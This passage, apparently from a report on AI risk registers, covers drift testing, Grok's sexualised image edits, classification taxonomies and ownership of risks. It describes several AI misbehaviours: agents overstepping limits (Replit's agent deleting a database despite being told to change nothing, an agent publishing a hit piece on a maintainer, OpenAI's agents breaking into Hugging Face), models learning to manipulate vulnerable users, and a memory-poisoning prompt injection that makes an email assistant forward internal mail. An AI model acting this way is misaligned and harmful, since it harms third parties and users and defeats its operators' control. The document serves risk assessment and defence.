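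Memory can also cause ordinary security losses. Al-Tawaha and colleagues give the example of a medical office assistant that stores one patient's records and later includes them in a reply to another patient with the same illness. This is a breach of confidentiality with no attacker, and an ISO/IEC 27001 assessment should list it. The team also built a monitor that checks what an agent has retrieved from memory before the agent replies. The monitor caught at least 97 per cent of the violations in two test settings, but roughly half of its alarms were false, judging by its F1 scores of 0.69 and 0.57.

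### Why approval at launch is not enough

An approval is evidence about the system the testers saw. After retraining, the shop has a different model, and an agent with memory can behave differently even if its model and version number stay the same. In the Baltimore simulation, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on the first day in four of the eight settings. By day 300, a simpler method that mapped a year of past crime was ahead in six. PredPol still had the best average over the whole period in seven settings, so choosing it could have been reasonable. But a test on the first day could not have shown how the ranking would change.

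The shop should therefore keep a working copy of what it approved, including the model, the standing instructions and the contents of the memory. It also needs a fixed set of test emails with agreed answers. Al-Tawaha and colleagues offer a good design for such a test. They froze the agent's memory at intervals and ran the same queries against each frozen copy, without saving the results, so that the test itself didn't change the agent. They then compared the answers with those of an agent without memory.

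Suppose the shop tests both versions on 200 emails. The approved agent wrongly grants 12 refunds and the current one grants 26. Only the current agent is wrong on 18 of the emails, and only the approved one is wrong on four. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance less than one time in 200, so the shop can be fairly confident that the agent has changed.

Each month's version has to be compared with the approved version, not just with the previous month's. Suppose wrongful refunds start at 6 per cent of test emails and rise by one percentage point a month. A rule that allows a monthly increase of up to two points will never raise an alarm, even though the rate reaches 18 per cent after a year. If the same two-point limit applies to the total increase since approval, it raises an alarm in the third month.

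The shop should also run the approved version on a sample of the current month's mail. If both versions do worse than they used to, the customers or the products have probably changed, but if only the current version does worse, the fault is more likely in what it has learned. When the returns policy changes, the shop also has to update the agreed answers, or the test will mark an agent's correct answers as wrong.

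Even a large fixed set of prompts detects only what it measures. Han and colleagues scored successive Meta models on the same 10,000 prompts, and the scores had a 0.95 correlation with changes in live heart reactions. A set that predicts hearts this well is still nearly useless for detecting that hearts have become the wrong goal. At least one measure should be one that ratings can't improve, such as whether each refund followed policy.

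Averages can hide drift that affects only a few people. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated user ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. At that rate, a random sample of 50 users has a 36 per cent chance of including no vulnerable users, so testers should deliberately include some.

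ISO's guidance calls for monitoring of systems that keep learning, and the AI Act has its feedback-loop rule for high-risk ones, but the shop still has to decide when to look again. Reasonable triggers for a new assessment would be:

- any retraining, new reward signal or change of model by the supplier, however minor it seems
- a set number of conversations or new memories since the last test
- a gap between the current and approved versions that exceeds a limit chosen in advance
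- an unexplained rise in refunds per thousand emails
- a report from an experienced tester that the agent seems wrong, even if the figures look fine

It is better to schedule tests of the agent by the number of conversations than by the calendar. The security survey cites simulations in which agents' behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, which it treats as a rough order of magnitude. At 100,000 replies a year, the shop's agent would pass 1,000 in less than four days, so an annual review would come far too late. A short automatic test every night and a fuller one before each retraining would be more sensible.

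The owner of this risk should be someone who can stop the retraining, clear the agent's memory and put the approved version back. They should practise this, because even OpenAI, which still had its earlier version, took about a day to restore it fully.

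## Harm to third parties and the Grok image edits

In January 2026, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, digitally undress real people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. No one broke into a system, and the people in the photographs had not asked for the edits. This is third-party impact, meaning harm to people who neither run an AI system nor chose to use it. Unlike the other four hazards, which are causes, it is a consequence.

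### What users could do with Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owned X at the time. Grok has its own account on X, and users could publicly ask it to alter an image. According to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, X introduced a feature for editing real photos on 29 December 2025. SpaceDaily quotes requests as simple as "put her in a bikini".

*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) traces a surge in Grok's image posts to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. Some of the women in them were famous, and others seemed to be ordinary users of X. One woman wrote "I didn't give you my permission" about a sexualised image of herself.

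### Three estimates of the scale

For the New York Times, Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images. One model picked out images of women and the other classified them as sexual or not, and people then checked a selection. They found that at least 41 per cent of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaling up gives

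4.6 million × 12,995 / 20,000 ≈ 3.0 million

The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000. Because 101 is a small count, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. Sampling error hardly affects the estimate of three million, but that estimate does depend on CCDH's definition, which included men and children and counted anyone in revealing clothing such as swimwear.

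The two headline figures therefore conflict less than they seem to, and a third count supports the lower one. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers more than 20,000 images, of which 53 per cent showed people in minimal attire. Women made up 81 per cent of that group, so about 43 per cent of all the images showed women in minimal attire, close to the newspaper's 41 per cent.

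These figures don't measure the number of victims, because some users may have edited photos of themselves or asked for people who don't exist, and one woman could appear in hundreds of images. But if even a small fraction of the 1.8 million edits were made without the consent of the people shown, that would still be a very large number. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

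### What X changed and what regulators have done

On 8 January, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images, but an edit made by a subscriber was just as harmful. A week later, X said that nobody could ask the account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new restrictions didn't cover Grok's app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

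Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Some images stayed available at their direct web addresses even after X removed the posts.

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States started investigations, and several countries banned Grok. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened its case on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in October, lists the case as open and reports no provisional finding against X. Ofcom has narrowed the investigation to illegal content. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

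The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks from their services. X had produced three annual risk reports, and none of them mentioned Grok. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that one report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. If she is right, X had a procedure that could have caught this harm, but it failed at the first step, choosing which systems to assess.

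### The EU ban on nudification apps

The outrage over Grok also led the European Union to ban "nudification" apps, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). These apps turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. The Digital Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added them to the practices that the AI Act prohibits, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

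It covers AI systems that create or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A separate point covers child sexual abuse material, with no exception for consent. A provider may not put such a system on the market in either of two situations:

- The system's purpose is to make this material.
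- The system foreseeably and repeatedly makes it without significant technical modification, and lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

An organisation that uses someone else's system breaks the ban only if it uses the system for this purpose, so an accidental image doesn't count. Fines go up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

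Lawmakers defined the ban by the material's effect on the person it depicts. The purpose and the safeguards only determine who is responsible. A provider therefore can't defend itself by showing that its systems were secure or that a user typed the request.

Grok, as it operated in January, seems to fit the second situation for any images that exposed intimate parts. But the ban would not cover many of the bikini edits, because the recitals (the explanatory text before the articles) exclude partly nude images that reveal no intimate parts. Other laws may still cover those edits.

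It is too early to judge enforcement. The day after the ban began to apply, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification sites. Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026) reports that the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are keeping such apps off their platforms.

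### Why a security assessment could find nothing wrong

An assessor who applied the three security properties to X in January could have passed it on all of them. Users mostly had Grok edit photos that were already public, so X had lost no confidential information. Grok posted each edit as a new image, so the original kept its integrity. The service was also available, and on 6 January X's head of product reported the highest engagement in the company's history, though he didn't mention the images.

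Access checks would also have passed, because users had permission to send requests. Grok did what they asked, and a specialist hired to trick it into misbehaving would have needed only a plain request.

A fake nude is false information, so it could count as a loss of integrity under the textbook definition. But the usual integrity controls wouldn't detect it, just as they wouldn't have detected Deloitte's invented books.

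Ofcom's investigation found one fault that a security team would recognise. In certain circumstances, users who had not proved their age could open age-gated pornography. X fixed this immediately. Ofcom says the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that prompted the investigation.

An ISO/IEC 27001 assessment starts with the organisation's information rather than with people like the woman in the photo. The impact assessment in clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 would consider the effects on her.

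### The agent that attacked a volunteer

Grok's users wanted the images they got. In February 2026, however, an AI agent harmed a third party even though, according to its operator, nobody had asked it to.

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library for Python. An account called crabby-rathbun submitted a request to add a small performance improvement that was clearly AI-generated, and Shambaugh closed the request. The account replied with a link to a roughly 1,100-word blog post it had written attacking him, as Willison recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

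Shambaugh investigated the attack in a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog. In one of them, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he reports that the agent's operator came forward anonymously. The operator described a "social experiment" in which the agent looked for bugs in scientific software and fixed them. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

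The agent took its personality from a text file that contained lines such as "Don't stand down" and invited it to edit the file as it learned. Shambaugh considers three explanations:

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | The hazard it would be |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the post by itself | 75% | Unsafe action, possibly after drift if the agent had rewritten its own file |
| The operator ordered or approved the post | 20% | Deliberate misuse |
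| A person wrote it and pretended to be an AI | 5% | No AI hazard, or misuse if the person used a chatbot |

The agent's activity record supports the first explanation. According to The Shamblog, the agent worked for 59 hours without a real break and published the attack eight hours in. But nobody can verify the operator's story, and the only activity logs are public. Shambaugh's odds are his own judgement about an attack on himself, though he sets out the evidence against his view fairly.

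It is clear who was harmed, although the cause is uncertain. The risk owner at an organisation that ran such an agent could record "harm to an outsider" on the first day but might never be able to identify the cause.

The operator had also taken sensible security precautions. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts so that it couldn't leak the operator's personal data, but this didn't protect Shambaugh.

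Shambaugh was harmed a second time when the news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. An editor had failed to catch the model error, and the site admitted it and retracted the article. The two harms to his reputation came within days of each other but would need different controls. A person approving the agent's posts before publication could have stopped the attack, and checking the quotations against what Shambaugh had written would have stopped the false article.

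### Where "third party" ends

Shambaugh's case can be compared with that of Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother died in November 2022. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It answered that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, C$650.88 more than the reduced fares would have cost.

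Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), because the chatbot is part of the airline's website. It awarded Moffatt the fare difference plus interest and fees, a total of C$812.02.

This looks like model error, although Air Canada never explained how the chatbot worked, so it could have been following a script. Either way, Moffatt was a customer who had chosen to ask the chatbot a question, not a third party. The tribunal based the airline's duty of care on the relationship between a service provider and a consumer.

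Suppose the chatbot had also told him, wrongly, that a rival airline had cancelled its flights to Toronto. The rival might have lost a sale through the same kind of error. But the rival had never used the chatbot and wasn't Air Canada's customer, so it would have needed a different legal argument to recover anything.

A customer of the company can still be a third party. Many of the women in the Grok images had accounts on X and had chosen to post photos there, but they hadn't chosen to have Grok edit those photos, so they were third parties with regard to Grok. The applicants whom the invented shop's program ranks are also third parties, because they chose to apply for a job but had no say in how the shop sorted the applications. A man who asks Grok to edit his own photo and dislikes the result is a user, not a third party.

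A risk owner can therefore ask whether the harmed person chose to use this system for this task. This question also excludes the suppliers that ISO/IEC 42001 calls third parties, unless the system harms them.

### Who is hurt and what went wrong

Each of the four causes can harm the organisation, its users or outsiders:

| What went wrong | Harm to the organisation or a user | Harm to an outsider |
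|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | Replit's agent deletes a customer's database | An agent publishes an attack on Shambaugh, if it acted alone |
| Prompt injection | A hidden line makes the shop's agent pay an attacker £200 | A hijacked office assistant leaks a job applicant's medical note |
| Model error | Moffatt pays too much for two flights | Deloitte's report credits a law professor with books she never wrote |
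| Drift from a learning loop | The shop's agent grants refunds against company policy | One of two identical districts gets every police patrol |

Third-party impact is not a fifth cause, because the right-hand column mostly needs no controls beyond those for whatever went wrong. The shop would test for invented facts in the same way whether they were about heaters or couriers. Third-party impact does change how severe the harm is, whom the company should consult, and who needs a way to complain.

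The Grok edits resulted from foreseeable misuse and missing safeguards. Internal documents cited by Vergnolle suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The edits are not in the table because none of the four causes fits them. Grok made what people asked for, so the images weren't errors, and it hadn't gone beyond its instructions. No hidden text had hijacked it, and there is no sign that it had drifted.

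So a risk owner who treats the five headings as a complete list of causes will have nowhere to record what went wrong with Grok. Filing it under "third-party impact" records who was harmed but not what to fix. The entry also has to name the misuse, because that is what the controls X eventually adopted address, such as refusing requests to put real people in revealing clothing.

### Harm that costs the organisation nothing

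Some risk managers would say that harm to outsiders does not need a separate heading. Organisations that hurt people get sued, fined or shamed, so the harm is already in the register as legal or reputational risk. They are partly right, since X had to restrict a popular feature and could still face large fines, and Air Canada had to pay. Listing the harm as a legal risk also gives the finance director a reason to approve the budget for controls.

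But the argument works only if the harm comes back to the organisation that caused it. A simple formula shows how much of it does:

expected cost to the organisation = *q* × *H*

*H* is the harm to the outsider, and *q* is the chance that the outsider traces it to the organisation and gets full compensation. Suppose the courier whom the shop's agent blames loses £600 in shifts. He never sees the agent's emails, so *q* may be only 5 per cent, and the expected cost to the shop is £30. A rule against naming individuals that costs £200 to build and test would save the courier £600, but it would look like a waste of money in a register of the shop's own losses.

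The chance can be close to zero in real cases. Shambaugh's attacker had an anonymous operator who, as far as anyone knows, has faced no consequences. Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a public reply, and he points out that most people would be less prepared than he was.

Sites that host sexual deepfakes have a similar advantage. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography, but found manipulated images online for only eight. They explain that the operators have little to fear because victims have to find and report the images, and because the EU's strictest duties apply to the largest platforms, while most of the harm is on small sites that are often outside the EU. Sites whose business is fake nudes also have no good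 reputation to lose.

Large companies can also cause harm without facing any legal cost. An edit that puts an adult in a bikini reveals no intimate parts, so the provider faces no fine for it under the new EU ban, but the woman in the picture is no less humiliated. If the register measured her harm by the likely fine, the recorded severity would depend on which edits lawmakers had banned.

A separate heading in the risk register won't restrain anonymous operators or offshore sites, which are unlikely to keep a register. It is useful to organisations that want to know what their systems do to people. The shop should record both the £30 it expects to pay and the £600 the courier stands to lose, and base its decision about the rule on the £600.

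The two figures can even move in opposite directions. Shambaugh could not find out who ran the agent, so an obvious improvement is for an organisation to put its name and a contact address on everything its agents publish or send. If that raised the courier's chance of compensation from 5 to 50 per cent, the shop's expected cost would rise from £30 to £300. A company that counted only its own losses would therefore have a reason to stay hard to find.

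## How a risk owner decides where a hazard belongs

The main incidents behind the five hazards differ on most of the points that a risk owner might use to sort them:

| Incident | Attacker needed? | Security loss? | Who suffered | Who could have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a database | No | Yes, of availability | Jason Lemkin, a customer | Replit |
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Yes | Yes, of confidentiality, if anyone had used it | Nobody, as far as anyone knows | Microsoft, and to some extent its customers |
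| Deloitte's invented references | No | Only if integrity includes accuracy | The Australian government, and the scholars whose work Deloitte misreported | Deloitte |
| ChatGPT's flattering update | No | No | Users | OpenAI |
| Grok's image edits | No, but users misused it | No | The people in the photographs | X and xAI |

A security loss can happen without an attacker, as when Lemkin lost his records though no one had attacked Replit. None of the five cases required a break-in, and even EchoLeak needed only an email.

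The people who were harmed generally could not change the main control. Lemkin could not separate Replit's databases, and a woman in a photograph could not change what Grok would draw. If a company waits for the injured party to fix the problem, or assigns the risk to whichever department complains first, the risk will often end up with an owner who can do nothing about it.

### Sorting by intent

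Many people separate AI safety from AI security by asking whether anyone meant harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines safety as avoiding unintended harm, and security as withstanding intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations.

A risk owner has good reason to ask whether a hazard could involve an attacker, because accidents and attacks can need different defences even when the damage is the same. For example, when Alice sends Bob a message, noise on the line might corrupt it, so she adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and Bob repeats the calculation. This catches accidents, but an attacker, Eve, can alter the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To detect this, Alice and Bob need a code that depends on a secret key they share.

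Sorting hazards by intent alone works less well. It puts the Replit deletion under safety, although ISO's security guidance also covers accidents. A company that applied this test strictly would take responsibility for accidental data loss away from the team that runs the backups.

The Grok case is the worst fit. Users asked for the images deliberately, so the harm was hardly an accident, but they didn't attack the system either. Lin and colleagues count deliberate misuse as a security matter, though they acknowledge that it is hard to place. Their main example is an attacker who uses prompt injection to get past a model's safety filters, whereas Grok's users only had to ask for the images.

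*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) has a related difficulty, because it is unclear whether an AI security incident requires an attacker. The paper defines such an incident as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm, such as an injury or a violation of rights. This definition doesn't mention an attacker, but the paper also distinguishes unethical uses of AI from security incidents by the absence of an attacker, and it asks people reporting an incident to record the attacker's malicious intent to confirm that the incident qualifies. An accidental deletion could therefore meet the definition but fail this check. The European standards body ETSI has chosen the paper's taxonomy as the basis for a reporting standard, so the ambiguity could affect real reports.

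### Sorting by cause

MIT's causal taxonomy uses intent together with two other factors. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, give each risk three codes:

- Entity: a human or an AI system causes the risk by a decision or action.
- Intent: the risk is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal.
- Timing: the risk occurs before or after deployment.

Each factor also has an "Other" code for risks that are unclear or fit both options. EchoLeak is easy to code as human, intentional and after deployment. The Replit deletion is AI, unintentional and after deployment. Deloitte's invented references could get the same three codes, even though the Replit problem needed restricted access to a database and the Deloitte problem needed someone to check that the cited books existed.

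The flattering ChatGPT update fits these categories badly. OpenAI's staff chose the reward signals, users supplied the ratings and the model learned from them, so the entity is probably "Other". The training took place between two releases of a model already in use, so the timing is also "Other". The only specific label left is "unintentional", which doesn't help anyone choose a control or an owner. Slattery and colleagues accept that their timing categories simplify repeated retraining. They also used "Other" often, for 21 per cent of the risks they coded for entity and 25 per cent of those they coded for timing.

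The taxonomy was built to compare what different frameworks cover, and it does that well, but it is less suitable for deciding who should act.

### Sorting by type of failure

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, sorts failures by what happens inside an agent. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, lists 27 types of failure, each under safety or security. Security failures cause a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, while safety failures often harm users or society, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025).

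The Replit deletion could go under at least three of the 27 types:

- "Prioritization leading to user safety issues" is a safety failure. In the example, an agent deletes a database's existing entries to make room for new ones.
- "Misinterpretation of instructions" is also a safety failure. A user wants to get rid of one record, and the agent deletes the whole table.
- "Excessive agency" is a security failure, in which an agent with too little direction does more than anyone expected.

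Two competent people could therefore put the same deletion on opposite sides of the table. In the example for excessive agency, a manager asks for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent dismisses the employee through the personnel system. This is clearly harmful, but it is hard to see which of the three security properties the company has lost.

The taxonomy is useful for testing because each entry describes a concrete failure that an engineer can try to reproduce. It is weaker on failures that don't involve an attacker. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven types, six of which describe attacks. The seventh is an agent revealing its own internal design, sometimes just because a user asked about it. The invented shop's drift towards refunds still has no obvious place in the taxonomy. The closest entry is bias amplification,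 in which an agent picks up a user's prejudices through its memory.

### A procedure for placing a hazard

The procedure below combines the ISO questions with the more useful parts of the published schemes. No standard contains it, and nobody has tested it in practice.

1. Write the hazard as a source, an event, a person harmed and a consequence.
2. Ask whether the event involves a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.
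3. Ask whether the hazard would remain if correct conventional software had the same access.
4. Ask whether the hazard needs an attacker.
5. If the AI system contributes to the hazard, decide whether the problem is a wrong output, a harmful action or a change over time.
6. On every entry, record which outsiders could suffer and how badly.
7. Give the entry to the person who can change the main control, and name a second owner if it belongs under both AI and security.

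The first step prevents entries such as "prompt injection" or "data leak", which are too vague to assess. A better entry would be "The agent can mistake text in an email for an instruction, so a stranger could make it send out fifty customers' addresses, which could expose those customers to fraud."

The source needs to be specific because the same event can be more or less serious depending on how it happens. Galdon Clavell and colleagues separate each risk from the mechanisms that produce it. For example, a model might reveal personal data that a user typed into it, or data that it memorised in training. They give the worst severity score to leaks of typed-in data when these happen in 60 per cent of trials, but to leaks of memorised data at 30 per cent, because a user who typed in the data is at least partly aware of the exposure.

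The third step extends a test that Nolte and colleagues proposed for vulnerabilities. "Conventional software" means a program that follows fixed rules. It has to be correct, because a faulty program could do almost anything, and it must have the same access, or the comparison would hide a permissions problem. If the hazard would become much rarer with such a program, the AI system is contributing to it. The second and third steps together decide the category:

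| Security loss? | Would it remain with correct conventional software? | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Information security |
| Yes | No | Both |
| No | No | AI |
| No | Yes | Neither by default, so it goes to whoever set the rules that the software follows |

A hazard belongs in the same category whether or not it needs an attacker, but the company should use that distinction to choose whether to test with ordinary emails, hostile ones or, as with refund drift, both.

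The main control for a hazard may lie outside the model. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen et al., 2026) describes an AI weapons detector at a Baltimore-area high school that mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun. Armed police handcuffed the student. The supplier could reduce such errors but probably never eliminate them, and it should own the error rate. The school could have required a person to check the image before anyone called for an armed response, so it should own the risk that a false alarm leads to a student being handcuffed.

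### The support agent's five hazards

For the invented shop's support agent, the procedure gives these results:

| Event | Security loss? | With correct conventional software | Attacker needed? | Entry | Outsiders at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent refunds the whole queue | No | Disappears, because it would pay only recorded returns | No | AI, harmful action | None obvious |
| A hidden line makes it forward fifty addresses | Confidentiality | Disappears, because it would treat the line as text | Yes | Both, harmful action | Anyone else living at those addresses |
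| It approves an extension lead for a heater | No | Disappears, because it would quote the manual | No | AI, wrong output | The customer's family and neighbours |
| Retraining makes it too generous | No | Disappears, because its rules would stay the same | No | AI, change over time | None obvious |
| It blames a courier for late parcels | No | Disappears, because it would report only the delivery status | No | AI, wrong output | The courier |

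The head of customer support owns the first and last entries because they can cap refunds and stop the agent from naming individuals. The heater entry goes to the product-safety manager, who can insist on fixed wording. Whoever can stop the monthly retraining owns the drift. The finance department would notice the missing money first, but it can't change the agent, so it should provide information rather than be the owner.

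The forwarded addresses need two risk owners. The head of support can limit which records the agent opens and where it sends mail. The operations director decides whether an agent with access to customer data should read strangers' email at all.

If the agent also wrote its accusation against the courier into the order record, that entry would need a security owner as well, because it would make the company's own data inaccurate.

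### An attacker's text in an agent's memory

Memory makes an attack harder to classify because the attack can continue to have effects after the attacker has gone. Bryan and colleagues built an email assistant on GPT-4o and let it decide what to remember. They sent it one email with a hidden rule for handling future messages, then 30 ordinary emails, ten of them on the rule's subject. The assistant forwarded internal correspondence to an outsider in four of those ten cases, and had not checked its memory in the other six.

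The researchers then told the assistant to check its memory before every reply. This instruction would normally make an assistant more helpful, but it roughly doubled the attack's success rate, to more than 80 per cent. Ten emails are a small sample, and the original rate could plausibly have been from 12 to 74 per cent, but the assistant's earlier failure to check its memory explains the difference well. The assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, so a general accuracy test would probably have missed the problem.

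This hazard belongs under both categories. It is an information-security risk because the company loses confidentiality, and an AI risk because a conventional mail program would store the rule as text without acting on it. A single successful attack changes the assistant's later behaviour, so the entry should record both a harmful action and a change over time.

The security owner controls what can enter the memory and where mail can go. The AI owner has to be able to inspect the memory, clear it and restore an approved copy. If a security team only deleted the attacker's email and closed the ticket, the rule would stay in the memory. Microsoft reports that it often found memory poisoning in a year of tests on deployed agents.

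### Permissions that nobody needs

Suppose the support agent's account can delete customer records, although its job never requires this. "Excessive permissions" sounds like one hazard, but the first step of the procedure produces two:

- A thief steals the account's password and deletes the records, so customers can't claim refunds.
- The agent deletes the records while trying to tidy up duplicates, with the same result for customers.

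The theft would be just as bad if the account belonged to conventional software, so it is a security risk. A correct conventional program would not do the tidying up, so that belongs under both AI risk and security risk. Removing the permission addresses both risks, and the administrator who controls the account should own them. If the agent needs to delete records, a second owner has to decide whether it should do so unattended. Amazon's dispute over its Kiro agent is also easier to handle as two entries, one for the engineer's overly broad role and one for what an agent does with it.

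Somebody could have narrowed the agent's permissions before nearly any incident, so broad permissions alone don't show where an incident belongs. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) lists 11 root causes and usefully reserves one of them, "unchecked authority", for incidents where no other cause applies. The agent must have done roughly what someone asked, but taken a high-impact step that a human process would have held for approval. Under this rule, the Replit deletion would probably count as "instruction disregard", even though narrower permissions would have been the best remedy, because Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing.

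### An intrusion by another company's agents

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and a smaller company could suffer a similar intrusion. Suppose a security company's AI agents enter a small shop's systems through a flaw in its accounting software and copy salary records and some customers' contact details. The security company calls this research, but the shop never agreed to it.

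For the shop, this is a conventional information-security risk, even though the intruders were AI agents. They read its records through business software, and human intruders who found the same way in could have done the same. Whoever manages that software and the access to it should own the risk. Using agents does affect the likelihood, because an attacker who can run many of them cheaply may find a weakness sooner. The shop might reasonably shorten its deadlines for fixing such weaknesses, but it doesn't need an AI entry to do that.

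The security company's position, by contrast, depends on what its researchers intended. If its agents went further than that, the company has to record an unsafe action. If the agents did exactly what the researchers wanted, the risk came from the company's own decision. In both cases, the shop's staff and customers were outsiders who had never agreed to take part.

Public databases may classify the event differently. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, excludes spyware, ordinary malware and general IT failures unless AI is part of how they work. AI was part of how this intrusion worked, so it would probably count. That rule makes sense for studying what AI does in the world, but the shop would gain nothing by sending the entry to the people who test its support agent.

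### One register or two

The best argument for a joint register is that the two kinds of risk affect each other. Lin and colleagues, who favour managing them together, point out that a security breach can cause a safety failure, and that attackers can exploit a flaw in a model's behaviour. Reducing one risk can also increase the other. If the shop trains its agent to resist instructions in emails, the agent may start ignoring customers who ask for delivery to a new address. With two registers, the security entry would improve, but nobody would connect the new complaints with the training.

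A joint register can also make unlike risks look more comparable than they are. Suppose the shop scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiplies them, and treats any risk that scores above 8. A leak with a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 3 scores 12, so the shop treats it. A house fire caused by bad heater advice, with a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5, scores 5, so the shop does not.

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) offers a more careful version. It sorts failures from more than 1,200 incidents into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. Its formula gives extra weight to severe outcomes, then adjusts the score for factors such as the system's setting and the risk that remains after treatment. This would probably move the fire up the list. But somebody still has to choose the weights, and a risk owner can't tell from a single number whether to change a password or retrain a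 model.

Confidentiality is a practical reason to keep some security entries separate from entries about other AI harms. A security entry may describe an unfixed weakness, so few people should see it. An entry about harm to couriers, however, would be better if a courier read it.

On balance, most organisations should use one register with separate criteria for security losses and for harm to people, and restrict access to the technical details. A large company that already has two registers can keep them if linked entries share a number and one person checks that no hazard is missing from both. This advice rests mostly on practical reasoning. Lin and colleagues argue for unified management from principle but don't test it on any organisation.

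### How consistently people classify AI incidents

A procedure is of limited use if two people apply it to the same hazard and get different answers. The shop can check this by having two employees sort the same hazards separately and counting how often they agree. Some agreement will be luck, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose the employees sort 40 hazards and agree on 30, so *P*ₒ is 0.75. Each puts 40 per cent of the hazards under AI, 30 per cent under security, 20 per cent under both and 10 per cent under neither. If they had chosen at random in those proportions, they would be expected to agree on 30 per cent of the hazards, so *P*ₑ = 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.64.

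A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With only 40 hazards, the true value could plausibly be between about 0.45 and 0.83. The ten disagreements are probably more useful than the score because they show which questions need clearer wording. After rewriting those questions, the shop should test them on new hazards, since the employees may remember their old answers.

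Raw agreement can be misleading when a category is rare. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) compares two people's labels for 300 records of how organisations responded to AI incidents. They agreed 97.3 per cent of the time on whether a record involved courts or law enforcement, with a kappa of 0.91. On protections against conflicts of interest they agreed 97.0 per cent of the time, but kappa was only 0.17. Nearly all of that agreement came from records that neither person put in the category, and only one record was put there by both.

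Studies of AI incidents have found moderate to perfect agreement between the people classifying them. Agreement tends to be highest for technical causes with written rules. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 when engineers relabelled 31 faults in a running AI service. The engineers chose from four broad causes and used a rulebook they had already revised after a trial.

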